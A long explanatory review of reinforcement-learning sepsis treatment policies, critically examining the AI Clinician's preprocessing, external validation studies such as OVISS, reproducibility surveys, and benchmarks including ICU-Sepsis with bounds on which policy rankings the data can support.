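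In the training data, 4.9% of stays that ended in discharge and survival had a vasopressor dose in the last step. The figure was 10.3% for patients whose stays the code had cut off and who later survived. Under the learned policy, 52.8% of simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival had a vasopressor dose in the last step, and 31.2% ended on a dose in the upper half of the recorded range.

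Ji's group suggests two causes. The cutoff makes some patients who still need the drug look as if they were discharged. The 4-hour step makes other patients look as if they stayed on the drug until they left, when staff had stopped it in the first few minutes of the last step. Both errors are fairly small in the data, but the policy makes them much larger by favouring treatments for which the model wrongly predicts a quick recovery.

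### A high dose based on six cases

The second patient whom Ji's group describes in detail was recovering well from coronary bypass surgery. Her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors and had given her diuretics to remove excess fluid. The policy recommended restarting both treatments, with 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours and 0.13 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute.

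The training data contained 632 visits to her state. Doctors most often chose 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. They did so on 161 of those visits, and 13 of those patients died. Doctors had given the recommended combination only 6 times, and all 6 patients survived. The program recommended the rarer treatment because its death rate in the data was 0%, against 8% for the common one. But if both treatments carried the same 8% risk, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

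In their rerun of the AI Clinician, Ji and colleagues found that the policy recommended treatments doctors almost never gave, although Komorowski and colleagues maintained that it does not. In the 100 states where doctors were least likely to follow the policy, they had chosen its recommended dose 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. That was enough for the dose to remain an option, because the AI Clinician removes actions that occur fewer than five times in a state. These 100 states made up 26% of all transitions in the training data. In 99 of them, the doctors' usual choice included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 and a large dose in 49.

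Ji's group trained a new model from the code, so the exact doses may differ from the published ones. But the five-case limit is the same, and a fixed count gives little protection in a state with hundreds of visits. Sun and Tang instead used a probability limit, which rules out any dose that doctors are estimated to give too rarely in the patient's current state. This handles rare treatments better than a fixed count if the model of the doctors is accurate.

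### How far did the code spread?

Nobody has an exact count of the papers that use the AI Clinician's code or data. By March 2019, four months after publication, Komorowski and colleagues knew of "well over a dozen" preprints that used their sepsis dataset. Programmers have since translated the code into Python at least three times, in *mimic sepsis*, *py ai clinician* and *AI Clinician MIMICIV*, which Guo and Sivaraman wrote for the newer database.

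Sun and Tang list the time steps used in 13 sepsis papers from 2017 to 2025, and give 4 hours as the only time step for ten of them. They are wrong about one of the ten, Jeter's, which used 1-hour steps. A shared time step doesn't prove shared code, but Sun and Tang's own study shows how details pass from one project to the next. They built on the Microsoft rewrite and used a window from 28 hours before onset to 52 hours after it, though the instructions for that rewrite still give 24 and 48 hours.

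Sun and Tang also reward survival at discharge or at the end of the trajectory, so patients still in intensive care when the data end apparently count as survivors. They seem to use a rule similar to the cutoff rule that Ji's group criticized in 2020. It may do less harm here, because their state summarizes the patient's whole history and could reflect how much time has passed.

Other faults took longer to attract attention. A footnote in Ji's paper mentions that two consecutive steps in one patient's record are 20 hours apart. In 2024, Luo and colleagues recognized such gaps as a general problem and excluded the affected patients. Wu and colleagues warn that health AI researchers often reuse data-processing code that nobody has carefully audited.

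*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) followed the data processing in Jeter's rebuild to create a sepsis simulator, although Jeter's group had chosen the rebuild's unusual cohort to examine a specific problem.

Reusing published preprocessing can also make an assumption seem better supported than it is. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) cites the AI Clinician's preprocessing to justify assuming that there are no unrecorded confounders. Preprocessing cannot justify this assumption, because it does not add information that the hospital never recorded.

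### How often do researchers share code and data?

The newest large survey of health AI suggests that other researchers can seldom try to repeat published results. Wu and colleagues searched 528 papers from three specialist conferences and 2,082 from the PubMed database, published between 2018 and 2024. They reported in March 2026 that 74% of the papers used private data or did not share code. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code, and this share changed little over time, while the share among conference papers rose. Papers on electronic health records, the field that includes sepsis policies, shared code least often.

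These figures are rough because the survey searched for keywords such as "GitHub" and the names of well-known datasets. When the team checked 30 papers by hand, half had used public data, but the search had found only a third. The search correctly estimated the share of papers with code, at 23%. It did not test whether the linked code was complete or would run.

*Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a review of research on synthetic health data, found that 65% of the papers used public health datasets, but only 25.5% linked to their code. Sepsis researchers who use MIMIC are in much the same position, since others can get the data and what they lack is usually the code.

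General machine-learning papers link to code more often, but the links often provide only part of what is needed to repeat the work. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) examined papers from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. In one group of 2,701 accepted papers, 1,851 linked to code, but only 946 provided the code for training the model. Even the training code would not be enough to reproduce a sepsis policy, because the cutoff rule and the missing Elixhauser index affect the data before training begins.

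## Do results hold on another hospital's records?

In the two best-known tests on outside records, the learned policies again scored higher than the doctors. This makes it less likely that one hospital's habits produced the advantage, but it is much weaker evidence that the policies would save lives. Both tests used weighted importance sampling on the same kind of records, so confounding and estimator bias could affect the outside results too.

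### What can a second database show?

Suppose a hospital measures lactate only in patients the staff are worried about. A policy trained on its records may recommend more aggressive treatment for anyone with a recent lactate result. At a hospital that measures lactate in everyone, the same policy would overtreat patients, and its score should fall. Testing on new patients also corrects for the luck that can make one of many models score best.

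Confounding is different because doctors everywhere give more treatment to patients who look ill. Suppose a drug has no effect. Half the patients look ill in a way the database does not record, and 40% of them die, compared with 10% of the others. If doctors give the drug to 80% of the ill-looking patients and 20% of the others, 34% of treated patients die and 16% of untreated ones. At a second hospital, where doctors give it to 70% of the ill-looking patients and 30% of the others, 31% of treated patients die and 19% of untreated ones. The second result appears to confirm that the drug is harmful.

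Some external tests use records from the same hospital, while others change more than the hospital. Ren and Liao described a test on MIMIC-IV as external validation, but they had trained their models on MIMIC-III, which comes from the same Boston hospital. In that test, noise in creatinine changed MedDT's doses by 0.10 and HCT-RL's by 0.01. The difference between the models therefore persists in another version of the Boston data, but the test doesn't show that it would persist elsewhere.

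*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tested its method in another country, on 4,404 patients from AmsterdamUMCdb. That database lacks four variables used in the main MIMIC-IV analysis, including two measures of clotting and a score for chronic illness. The researchers therefore trained a second reward model on the variables that both databases share, applied it unchanged in Amsterdam, and trained new policies on the patients there. This tests whether the reward model and the training method work elsewhere, but not whether a policy learned from MIMIC-IV would suit patients in Amsterdam.

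The definition of sepsis can also differ between datasets. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* used Sepsis-3 for MIMIC-III, but relied on the hospital's own sepsis label for 571 patients from Peking University Third Hospital. If a policy scores differently there, the cause could be differences in the patients, their treatment or the label.

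Even when hospitals use the same definition, their patients can fall ill at different times. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* describes an attempt to move a warning score built on MIMIC-III, a Boston database, to a Dutch ICU. Only 38 of the score's 54 predictors could be readily matched to the Dutch records. Among patients with sepsis, 31% developed shock in the Dutch unit and 23% in Boston. Shock began a median of 44.4 hours after ICU admission in the Dutch unit and 19.6 hours in Boston. A window covering the first 72 hours would miss the start of shock in at least a quarter of the Dutch shock patients.

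### The AI Clinician on the Philips archive

The 2018 test of the AI Clinician changed the hospitals, the outcome and the time window at once. The Boston data used a window around the onset of sepsis, while the test on the Philips eRI archive used the first 72 hours of the stay and included only patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of ICU admission. Komorowski and colleagues explained in 2019 that setting a separate window for each patient was not computationally feasible in eRI, which held over 3.3 million patients and 2.4 terabytes of data.

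A patient who became septic at hour 30 contributed 30 hours of treatment before onset and 42 hours after it. One who arrived with sepsis contributed only treatment after onset. The test left out everyone who developed sepsis later in the stay.

Many hospitals in the archive recorded prescriptions but not infusion pump rates, so their records did not show how much of a drug a patient received. Norepinephrine prescriptions alone had more than 10,000 free-text labels. Komorowski's group required an average of at least six dose records a day and excluded hospitals for any year they fell short. Jeter and colleagues objected that all six records could fall within one 4-hour step and leave the other 20 hours blank. By comparison, MIMIC-III averaged 20.4 fluid records and 31.1 vasopressor records a day.

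Komorowski's group replied that a hospital's lack of IT staff is unlikely to change how its patients respond to fluids. That is a fair defence of excluding those hospitals, but it does not address the point about gaps in the remaining records.

The two groups also disagreed about how common sepsis was in the archive. Jeter's group calculated 83.5%, called the figure absurd and blamed the exclusions. Komorowski's group put it at about 10.4%. Both figures count the same 107,450 patients with sepsis but divide by different totals:

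- **10.4%** is their share of 1,030,013 patients, including 901,383 who had no recorded antibiotic or no recorded culture.
- **83.5%** is their share of the 128,630 patients who remain when those 901,383 are left out.

Jeter's figure is therefore roughly the share of patients with a suspected infection who also had a SOFA score of at least 2. A high share is expected because the query assumed every patient's score was zero before the infection. Komorowski's denominator is the right one for incidence, but 10.4% is probably too low because some hospitals did not send their medication orders to the archive. Jeter calculated that 31.4% of patients in MIMIC-III had sepsis.

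The two databases' results differ more seriously for fluids, one of the policy's two treatments. The AI Clinician paper plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the recommended dose. Jeter's group noted that among patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended, mortality nearly doubled in MIMIC-III but did not change in the Philips archive.

Komorowski's group pointed out that the Boston test set had only 3,417 patients, which made its curve noisy. They also acknowledged that the plot averages the gaps over a stay, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. Their new plots used absolute differences instead. They gave the size of the Philips cohort as 80,257, up from 79,073 in the original paper, and did not explain the change.

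The Philips archive could also have helped settle the dispute over the zero-drug policy, but the AI Clinician paper scored that policy only on the Boston test patients. If giving no drugs had also scored higher than the doctors' treatment on the Philips records, the learned policy's high score there would have been weak evidence that it was better.

### When should doctors add vasopressin?

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors usually add when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. The rule was tested much more broadly on outside data than most treatment policies are.

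They trained the rule on 3,608 patients treated at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023. Each patient's trajectory was divided into one-hour steps, starting after the onset of shock. It ended at 120 hours, or earlier if the patient died, left the ICU or had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours. The state had 14 hourly variables, including lactate, blood pressure and the norepinephrine dose. At each step the rule either started vasopressin or did not.

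The researchers then tested the rule on 628 other patients from the California hospitals and on 10,217 patients from three outside datasets: MIMIC-IV, eICU-CRD and records from 18 University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) hospitals.

| Outside dataset | Patients | Share of all admissions | Median lactate at onset (mmol/L) | Ventilated at onset | Died in hospital | Doctors gave vasopressin | Rule would give it |
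|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 4.0% | 1.8 | 1% | 38% | 48% | 87% |
| eICU-CRD | 910 | 0.5% | 1.8 | 8% | 28% | 20% | 89% |
| UPMC | 6,251 | 6.1% | 2.8 | 57% | 43% | 24% | 87% |

The article gives one definition for all the datasets: a first episode of septic shock under the Sepsis-3 criteria in a patient already receiving norepinephrine. Those criteria require a lactate above 2 mmol/L, but the median lactate at onset in MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD was 1.8, so more than half the patients were below the threshold. They may have qualified through a measurement from another hour.

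The definition also found septic shock in one in 25 admissions in MIMIC-IV but only one in 220 in eICU-CRD, so it probably missed many cases in eICU-CRD. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, argue that researchers cannot reliably identify septic shock under Sepsis-3 in either database, and ask for a fuller account of how OVISS selected its patients. *Landmark-based early perfusion phenotyping for prognostic stratification in septic shock* was more cautious. It used Sepsis-3 in MIMIC-IV but diagnoses in eICU-CRD, and did not present the second analysis as full external validation.

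The ventilation figures are also hard to believe. In the AI Clinician's cohort from the same Boston hospital, 55% of patients with sepsis were on a ventilator at some point in the 72-hour window. OVISS reports 1% at the onset of shock and 9% over the whole trajectory. It gives the 9% as 225 patients, but 225 is only 7% of 3,056 and is also the count for the California test group. Anyone reusing the figures should check the erratum of 6 May 2025 that Lesnick lists in a summary of the study.

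### Did following the rule save lives?

OVISS evaluated the rule with two methods. With one of them, WIS, the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). For the 628 California test patients alone, it was 15 points higher (95% interval −48 to 129).

The WIS result is of little use for judging the effect on deaths. According to *OVISS*, a May 2025 review on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, the reward subtracted 20 points for a death. It added 1 point for each hour of survival, 3 for a falling SOFA score, and 1 each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. About 41% of the outside patients died, so preventing every death would remove an average penalty of only about 8 points per patient. If the advantage of 31 is measured in these points, most of it must come from the points for hourly survival and signs of improvement.

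The reward can also rank patients strangely. In The Bottom Line's example, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival. A patient who dies in the ICU after 44 hours earns the same, because 44 − 20 = 24.

The better-known result comes from a regression on deaths in hospital. For each hour, the researchers checked whether the doctor's decision matched the rule's, and they weighted patients to adjust for recorded differences. A match was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If this ratio applied to a patient's overall odds, mortality would fall from 41% to about 36%.

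An hour also counts as a match when the rule and the doctor both hold off. That is more likely in less severely ill patients, so the result depends on how well the regression adjusts for severity. The regression did not adjust for the infection's source, the test results identifying the microbe, or the time it took to control the source.

Kalimouttou and colleagues measured the possible effect of such gaps with an E-value. This is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both following the rule and dying to explain the whole association. For a common outcome, the usual method first approximates the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, √0.81 = 0.90. It then inverts this to get RR = 1.11 and calculates

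E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could account for the apparent benefit if it changed the probabilities of following the rule and of dying by a factor of 1.46 in opposite directions. A factor of 1.27 would be enough to move the upper end of the interval from 0.91 to 1, making the result statistically non-significant. Effects of this size are plausible in septic shock, where late antibiotics or an uncontrolled infection can strongly affect survival.

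The team also ran two tests that should have shown no association. The first used an outcome that treatment should not affect, whether death fell in an odd or an even time block, and gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (interval 0.94 to 1.44). The second replaced the rule with one that started vasopressin in everyone two hours after onset, and gave 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither result was significant, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a bias about as large as the reported benefit.

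Changes to the design weakened the finding. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The result was also non-significant with 2-hour steps and when every part of the reward had the same weight. Among patients whose doctors had started vasopressin within 12 hours, matching the rule made no clear difference.

Few patients received exactly what the rule recommends. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients who received it, but only 338 of them started it in the recommended hour. If these counts refer to the 10,217 outside patients, another 509 neither received vasopressin nor had a recommendation for it, so treatment matched the rule throughout for only about 8%. The Bottom Line warns that the regression gives such rare matches large weights. The team capped the weights, but The Bottom Line asks how many needed capping and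 how accurately the study modelled the doctors' decisions.

Murray and colleagues add that OVISS compared its learned rule with poor alternatives. The three simple rules started vasopressin at a lactate above 4 mmol/L, at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours. All three did worse than the doctors, but they start the drug later than guidelines suggest. Murray and colleagues propose thresholds of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 6 hours. The learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, close to the proposed 0.25, so a simple threshold might do about as well.

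Murray's group cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, and considers the benefit in OVISS larger than expected. Converted to the same scale, the OVISS result is about 0.88, just inside that interval. The trials tested whether to give these drugs rather than when, so they neither confirm nor refute the rule.

Other observational studies give reasons for caution. Rimawi (2025) concludes in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* that survival depends more on how sick a patient is when vasopressin starts than on the exact timing. OVISS found that matching the rule halved the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, but *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* found no kidney benefit from early vasopressin in patients with cirrhosis, and repeated its analysis in a second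 database. Both results may be right, because the cirrhosis study did not require patients to have sepsis.

OVISS is a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, and Kalimouttou's group also calls for one. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

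### An electrolyte policy in two health systems

An outside test can also examine a policy's recommendations without estimating its value. In *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care*, Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues (2022) used 13,234 hospital visits from the University of Pennsylvania Health System, divided into 6-hour steps, to learn policies for replacing potassium, magnesium and phosphate. The reward penalized blood levels outside the normal range and the cost of treatment. In Pennsylvania, the policies recommended potassium 62% less often than doctors gave it and magnesium 64% less often. All three policies also scored higher than the doctors under FQE.

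The team then applied the policies to 40,000 ICU visits from MIMIC-IV, where they again recommended less frequent replacement and more oral doses. The article does not give the policies' estimated value on these records. The result therefore shows that the policies make similar recommendations on both sets of records, but it does not show whether patients would do equally well.

The article also leaves unclear which policies the team tested. The results section describes policies learned in Pennsylvania and applied in Boston, but the methods section describes a training set of 32,000 Boston visits and a state with 63 variables, compared with 52 in Pennsylvania. A policy built for 52 inputs cannot run on 63 without changes. The article reports the same numbers of training samples for both databases, such as 54,228 for potassium, although the Pennsylvania training set had 7,000 visits and the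 Boston set had 32,000, so at least one set of numbers is probably a copying error.

### One definition for several databases

Tools such as the R package ricu let researchers avoid writing a new query for every database. ricu defines clinical concepts such as lactate once and lists the matching codes and units in each database. A researcher can then request lactate from MIMIC, eICU-CRD, HiRID or AmsterdamUMCdb and get tables in the same format. ricu can also calculate SOFA scores and apply the Sepsis-3 definition. The user chooses whether a suspected infection requires both an antibiotic and a culture or only one of them, so two groups using ricu can still select different patients.

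YAIB (Yet Another ICU Benchmark) uses ricu to build cohorts for prediction tasks, such as forecasting death or the onset of sepsis. BlendedICU combines several ICU databases and converts them to OMOP, a common structure for health records. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is a simpler format in which each row contains a patient, a time, an event code and, if there is one, a numerical value. Software written for MEDS can read any database in that format, but the databases may still use different codes for the same drug.

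These tools help most with measurements, which prediction models need. A treatment policy also needs doses, and no tool can recover a pump rate that a hospital never recorded. Someone still has to decide whether a missing dose means zero and how to count drugs given together. The AI Clinician converted vasopressin to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine and added it to the other vasopressors, so its policy cannot represent the choice that OVISS studied.

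Studies define even "fluid volume" differently. The AI Clinician counted blood products and adjusted fluids for their salt concentration, while OVISS excluded transfusions and the fluid used to deliver medicines. A shared extraction tool makes it easier to apply either rule to every database, but researchers still have to choose the rule, the time step, the dose levels and the reward.

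## Do shared benchmarks make results comparable?

Shared benchmarks make some results comparable, but the comparisons are most exact when the patients are simulated. Some benchmarks release the code that selects patients, so that different studies can use the same ones. Researchers still choose the dose levels, the reward and the estimator, and any of these can change which policy looks best. Other benchmarks use simulated patients, which lets researchers calculate or directly measure how well a policy does. But someone has to decide how those patients respond to treatments that doctors rarely gave.

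### Shared patients and code

*MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2020) provides a program that turns MIMIC-III into hourly tables. By default it selects 34,472 patients aged 15 or over whose first ICU stay lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. It also merges codes that mean the same thing, such as the separate codes for heart rate in the hospital's older and newer record systems. Two groups that run it with the same settings on the same version of the database should therefore get the same patients and measurements.

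MIMIC-Extract's default tables are of little use for learning a sepsis policy. They cover intensive-care patients in general and record only whether each treatment was given in a given hour, so researchers can't build the usual 25 dose combinations from them. Missing treatment data count as no treatment. Users can change the criteria for including patients with a few settings or add their own database queries for doses, but then two papers that cite MIMIC-Extract may again use different data.

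MIMIC-Extract's benchmark tasks are all predictions, but its vasopressor results are relevant to estimating the behaviour policy. A recurrent network predicted whether a patient would stay on vasopressors with an AUROC of 0.98, but predicted when doctors would start them with an AUROC of only 0.72. A model of the doctors can therefore look accurate because treatment usually continues from one hour to the next, and still predict new decisions poorly.

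A newer benchmark, *MIMIC-Sepsis*, shows a pattern similar to the one in that 2020 experiment. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict whether a patient would need vasopressors in the next 24 hours. Its AUROC was 0.927 with treatments among the inputs and 0.810 without them. Part of the difference probably comes from patients who were already on vasopressors.

*MIMIC-Sepsis* standardizes much more of the setup for learning a treatment policy. Its code selects patients with sepsis, divides their stays into 4-hour steps, fills gaps in the measurements and converts fluids and vasopressors to common units. Its four tasks are still predictions (death in hospital, length of stay, need for vasopressors and septic shock), and Huang's group leaves policy learning to future work. To compare policies learned from this cohort, two groups would have to agree on dose levels, reward, discounting,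 a model of the doctors' decisions and an estimator. Using the same patients is not enough, since Yu and Huang moved estimated mortality from 11.3% to 17.2% by changing only the reward.

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, compared policies from six methods, using records from MIMIC-IV. Three of the methods produce policies that a doctor could adjust to give more weight to survival or to a shorter stay, and the other three produce fixed policies. The paper doesn't include its rule for selecting patients or a link to its code, so other groups can't add a method to the comparison.

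The table shows the estimates when only survival counts. The first three methods are the adjustable ones, and DDQN is a variant of the deep Q-network.

| Method | WIS | Width of WIS interval | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT (a decision transformer) | 0.913 | 0.621 | 0.529 |
| Adaptive CPQL | 0.760 | 0.889 | 0.325 |
| Conditioned CPQL | 0.707 | 0.918 | 0.352 |
| CQL | 0.883 | 0.005 | 0.502 |
| DDQN | 0.664 | 0.002 | 0.574 |
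| Imitation of doctors | 0.045 | 0.824 | 0.529 |

DDQN ranks fifth according to WIS and first according to FQE. Imitating doctors ranks far behind every other method according to WIS, but ties for second according to FQE. Bansal and Sharma favour PEDA DT and write that it beat both versions of CPQL in nearly all the weightings of the two goals that they tried. That is true according to FQE, with wins in all 11 weightings, but not according to WIS, with wins in only 6.

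Some of the WIS scores also look wrong. Each of the three fixed policies has one value for survival and one for length of stay, so its score should change linearly between them as the weighting changes. The score for imitation does this, falling from 0.904 to 0.045. But CQL scores 0.883 and DDQN scores 0.664 at every weighting, which is possible only if each policy has exactly the same return on both goals, and their FQE scores do change with the weighting. The constant scores probably come from an error in the calculation or from very few matching patients.

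### A simulator built from hospital records

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, avoided the need for an estimator by turning sepsis records from MIMIC-III into a simulator that fits in a few tables of probabilities. Solving a set of linear equations gives the exact value of any policy in the simulator. Anyone can download the tables without applying for access, because they contain only summary statistics. The creators of MIMIC confirmed that researchers may publish such models if there is no straightforward way to reconstruct individual patients' data.

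Choudhary's group built the simulator in six steps:

1. They extracted about 17,000 patients with sepsis by the AI Clinician's procedure and kept its time steps and 25 dose combinations.
2. They clustered the patients' conditions into about 750 states, again as in the AI Clinician.
3. They counted how often doctors gave each treatment in each state. A treatment needs more than 20 records in a state to count as supported there. They dropped states with no supported treatment, which left 713.
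4. For each supported treatment, they turned the recorded moves to each next state into probabilities, as the AI Clinician group had done.
5. For every unsupported treatment, they filled in the average of these probabilities over the state's supported treatments.
6. They set the reward to 1 if the patient was alive at 90 days and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A policy's value is therefore the share of simulated patients who survive.

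The 713 states and 25 treatments make 17,825 state-treatment pairs, and the current version estimates only 2,238 of them (13%) from data, an average of about three treatments per state.

Suppose that in one state doctors gave no drugs 200 times, a little fluid 60 times and a low dose of vasopressor 30 times. They gave the maximum dose of both drugs 4 times, and all 4 patients died. Those deaths don't affect the simulator's response to the maximum dose. A policy that gives that dose in this state gets the same result as one that picks at random among the three common treatments.

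Choudhary and colleagues chose this design on purpose. They think a policy should not be able to choose an unsupported treatment, because nobody knows what would happen next, so they publish a list of supported treatments for each state for algorithms to choose from. But many standard programs require every action to be available in every state, so the simulator also needs some response to unsupported treatments.

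The benchmark's designers rejected making unsupported treatments fatal, because much of an algorithm's early progress would then consist of learning to avoid artificial deaths. They also decided against treating each unsupported treatment as a copy of one supported treatment, because the choice of which to copy might affect how algorithms learn. Averaging over the supported treatments avoids both problems and does not change which policy is best.

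Choudhary's group also raised the threshold for counting a treatment as supported from 5 records, which the AI Clinician used, to 20. In an otherwise identical simulator with the old threshold, 96% of patients survived under the best policy and stays averaged 24.8 steps. With the new threshold, the figures were 88% and 11.0 steps. In the hospital data, 77% of patients survived and stays averaged 13.3 steps. The group suspects that the old threshold let policies exploit rare treatments that had gone well by chance.

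The new threshold makes such luck less likely but does not rule it out. If a treatment carries an 8% risk of death, the chance that 21 patients who receive it will all survive is about 17%.

Clustering is another source of chance. Choudhary's group built 30 versions of the simulator from different random starts, found no significant differences in their properties, and released one, so everyone who uses it has the same states. But the best treatments could differ under another clustering even if the overall properties were similar. When Gottesman's group re-clustered its patients, the new policies agreed with the original only about a quarter of the time.

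### What can ICU-Sepsis compare?

ICU-Sepsis allows a fair comparison of algorithms that learn by trial and error, and a more precise one than any study on hospital records can make. Choudhary and colleagues ran five standard algorithms with 1,000 random seeds each. Their policies' average survival rate ranged from 79% for Sarsa, an older method, to 86% for a deep Q-network and for PPO, a widely used policy-learning method. The best possible rate was 88%.

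The algorithms needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated stays to reach stable performance, and they could try any treatment during those stays. A researcher with old records has perhaps 17,000 stays and cannot test other treatments on those patients. A good result in this test therefore does not show that an algorithm would learn well from records. Researchers can test that by generating a fixed set of simulated records and training the algorithm only on those.

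The ICU-Sepsis simulator also differs from the hospital data in clinically important ways. Under the clinicians' own policy, simulated stays average 9.2 steps, 30% fewer than the real ones. The simulator follows the AI Clinician's procedure, so the artificial endings that Ji's group found in that procedure's code may partly explain the shorter stays. Choudhary and colleagues warn that the simulator "should not be used to draw conclusions that guide medical practice".

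### What happens after a rare treatment?

In the ICU-Sepsis simulator, choosing treatments at random gives a survival rate of 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. Choudhary's group explains that the simulator contains only treatments doctors often used, so even random choices are reasonable.

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) showed in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* how much such scores depend on the averaging. The ICU-Sepsis software also offers a rule under which an unsupported treatment leads to death, which its designers rejected as a default. With this rule, the survival rate falls to 0.008 for the random policy and to 0.416 for the clinicians.

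The second rule does not describe care realistically, since 77% of the real patients survived. The clinicians' score falls so far because they often give a treatment that is rare for the patient's state. Unsupported treatments make up 12% of the simulated clinicians' decisions, and 48% of their patients receive at least one.

Alif's group used the two rules to work out what the supported data can establish. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, a policy's value is

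V = A + p × q

where *A* is the probability that a patient survives without ever receiving an unsupported treatment, *p* is the probability of receiving at least one, and *q* is the survival rate of the patients who do. The supported treatments determine *A* and *p*, but the simulator's data contain no information about *q*.

If every patient who receives an unsupported treatment dies, *q* is 0 and the value is *A*, which is a lower bound because no outcome is worse than death. If all of them survive, *q* is 1 and the value is *A* + *p*, an upper bound that requires no assumption about rare treatments. For the clinicians, *A* is 0.416 and *p* is 0.476, so the value is between 0.416 and 0.892.

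To get a narrower range, Alif and colleagues assume that giving a rare, unsupported treatment once and then following the policy is no better than the average result of the supported treatments in that state. Under this assumption, the score from the averaging rule is an upper bound.

The assumption is reasonable if doctors avoid a treatment because it harms patients like these, but it may be wrong if they have overlooked the treatment. Finding overlooked treatments is one reason to use reinforcement learning, and the benchmark's data cannot show whether any exist.

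The table gives the bounds for six policies. BCQ and CQL are the batch-constrained and conservative forms of Q-learning.

| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound with no hidden benefit | Upper bound without the assumption | Patients given an unsupported treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0% |
| BCQ, supported treatments only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0% |
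| BCQ, any treatment | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 | 13% |
| CQL, any treatment | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 4% |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 | 48% |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 99% |

### Which rankings can the data support?

Alif and colleagues call a comparison certified if one policy's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The best possible policy is certified to beat unrestricted BCQ without any assumption, because its lower bound is 0.875 and unrestricted BCQ's upper bound is 0.838. Restricted BCQ is certified to beat unrestricted BCQ only if rare treatments are assumed to have no hidden benefit, and then only narrowly, with a lower bound of 0.803 against an upper bound of 0.802. Without that assumption, no policy is certified to beat the clinicians or even random treatment.

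The formula also shows how wrong the assumption would have to be to change a ranking. The averaging rule implies that 77% of the clinicians' patients who receive an unsupported treatment survive. The clinicians would do better than restricted BCQ if the true figure were above 81%, and better than the best possible policy only if it were above 96%. The claim that the best possible policy beats the clinicians is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the assumption than the same claim about restricted BCQ.

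In the hospital records, 77% of all the real patients survived. This figure can be used to check the simulator's results for the clinicians' own treatment decisions, but not for a learned policy that departs from them.

To see how often rankings are certified, Alif's group generated 50 datasets of 10,000 simulated stays each. From each dataset, 20 learning methods produced 50 policies in several versions, some restricted to supported treatments and some not. With the assumption, 72.9% of policy pairs were certified. But in most of these pairs, neither policy ever used an unsupported treatment, so the rule for filling in the gaps did not affect them.

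Among pairs where at least one policy used unsupported treatments, only 6.6% were certified without the assumption and 46.3% with it. The 46.3% fell to 24.9% when rare treatments were allowed a tenth of their largest possible hidden benefit. For unrestricted BCQ, that tenth would raise survival by only 0.4 percentage points. So when a leaderboard includes policies that use unsupported treatments, many of its rankings depend on what the designers assumed about those treatments.

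ICU-Sepsis also cannot show whether it is worthwhile to keep a policy close to the doctors' treatments, as methods such as BCQ and CQL are designed to do. Under the averaging rule, replacing a policy's unsupported treatments with random supported ones does not change its score. If unsupported treatments lead to death instead, the best policy never uses them. With either rule, limiting a policy to supported treatments does not lower the best score it can reach in the simulator, even if some rare treatment would save lives in a hospital.

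### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true values for ICU-Sepsis, so Alif's group tested the method on simulators whose true values can be calculated. One was the sepsis simulator that Tang and Wiens had used to compare estimators. The others were Garnet problems, which are artificial decision problems with randomly generated transitions. The group simulated hospital records, built benchmarks from them in the same way as ICU-Sepsis, and compared the certified rankings with the true ones.

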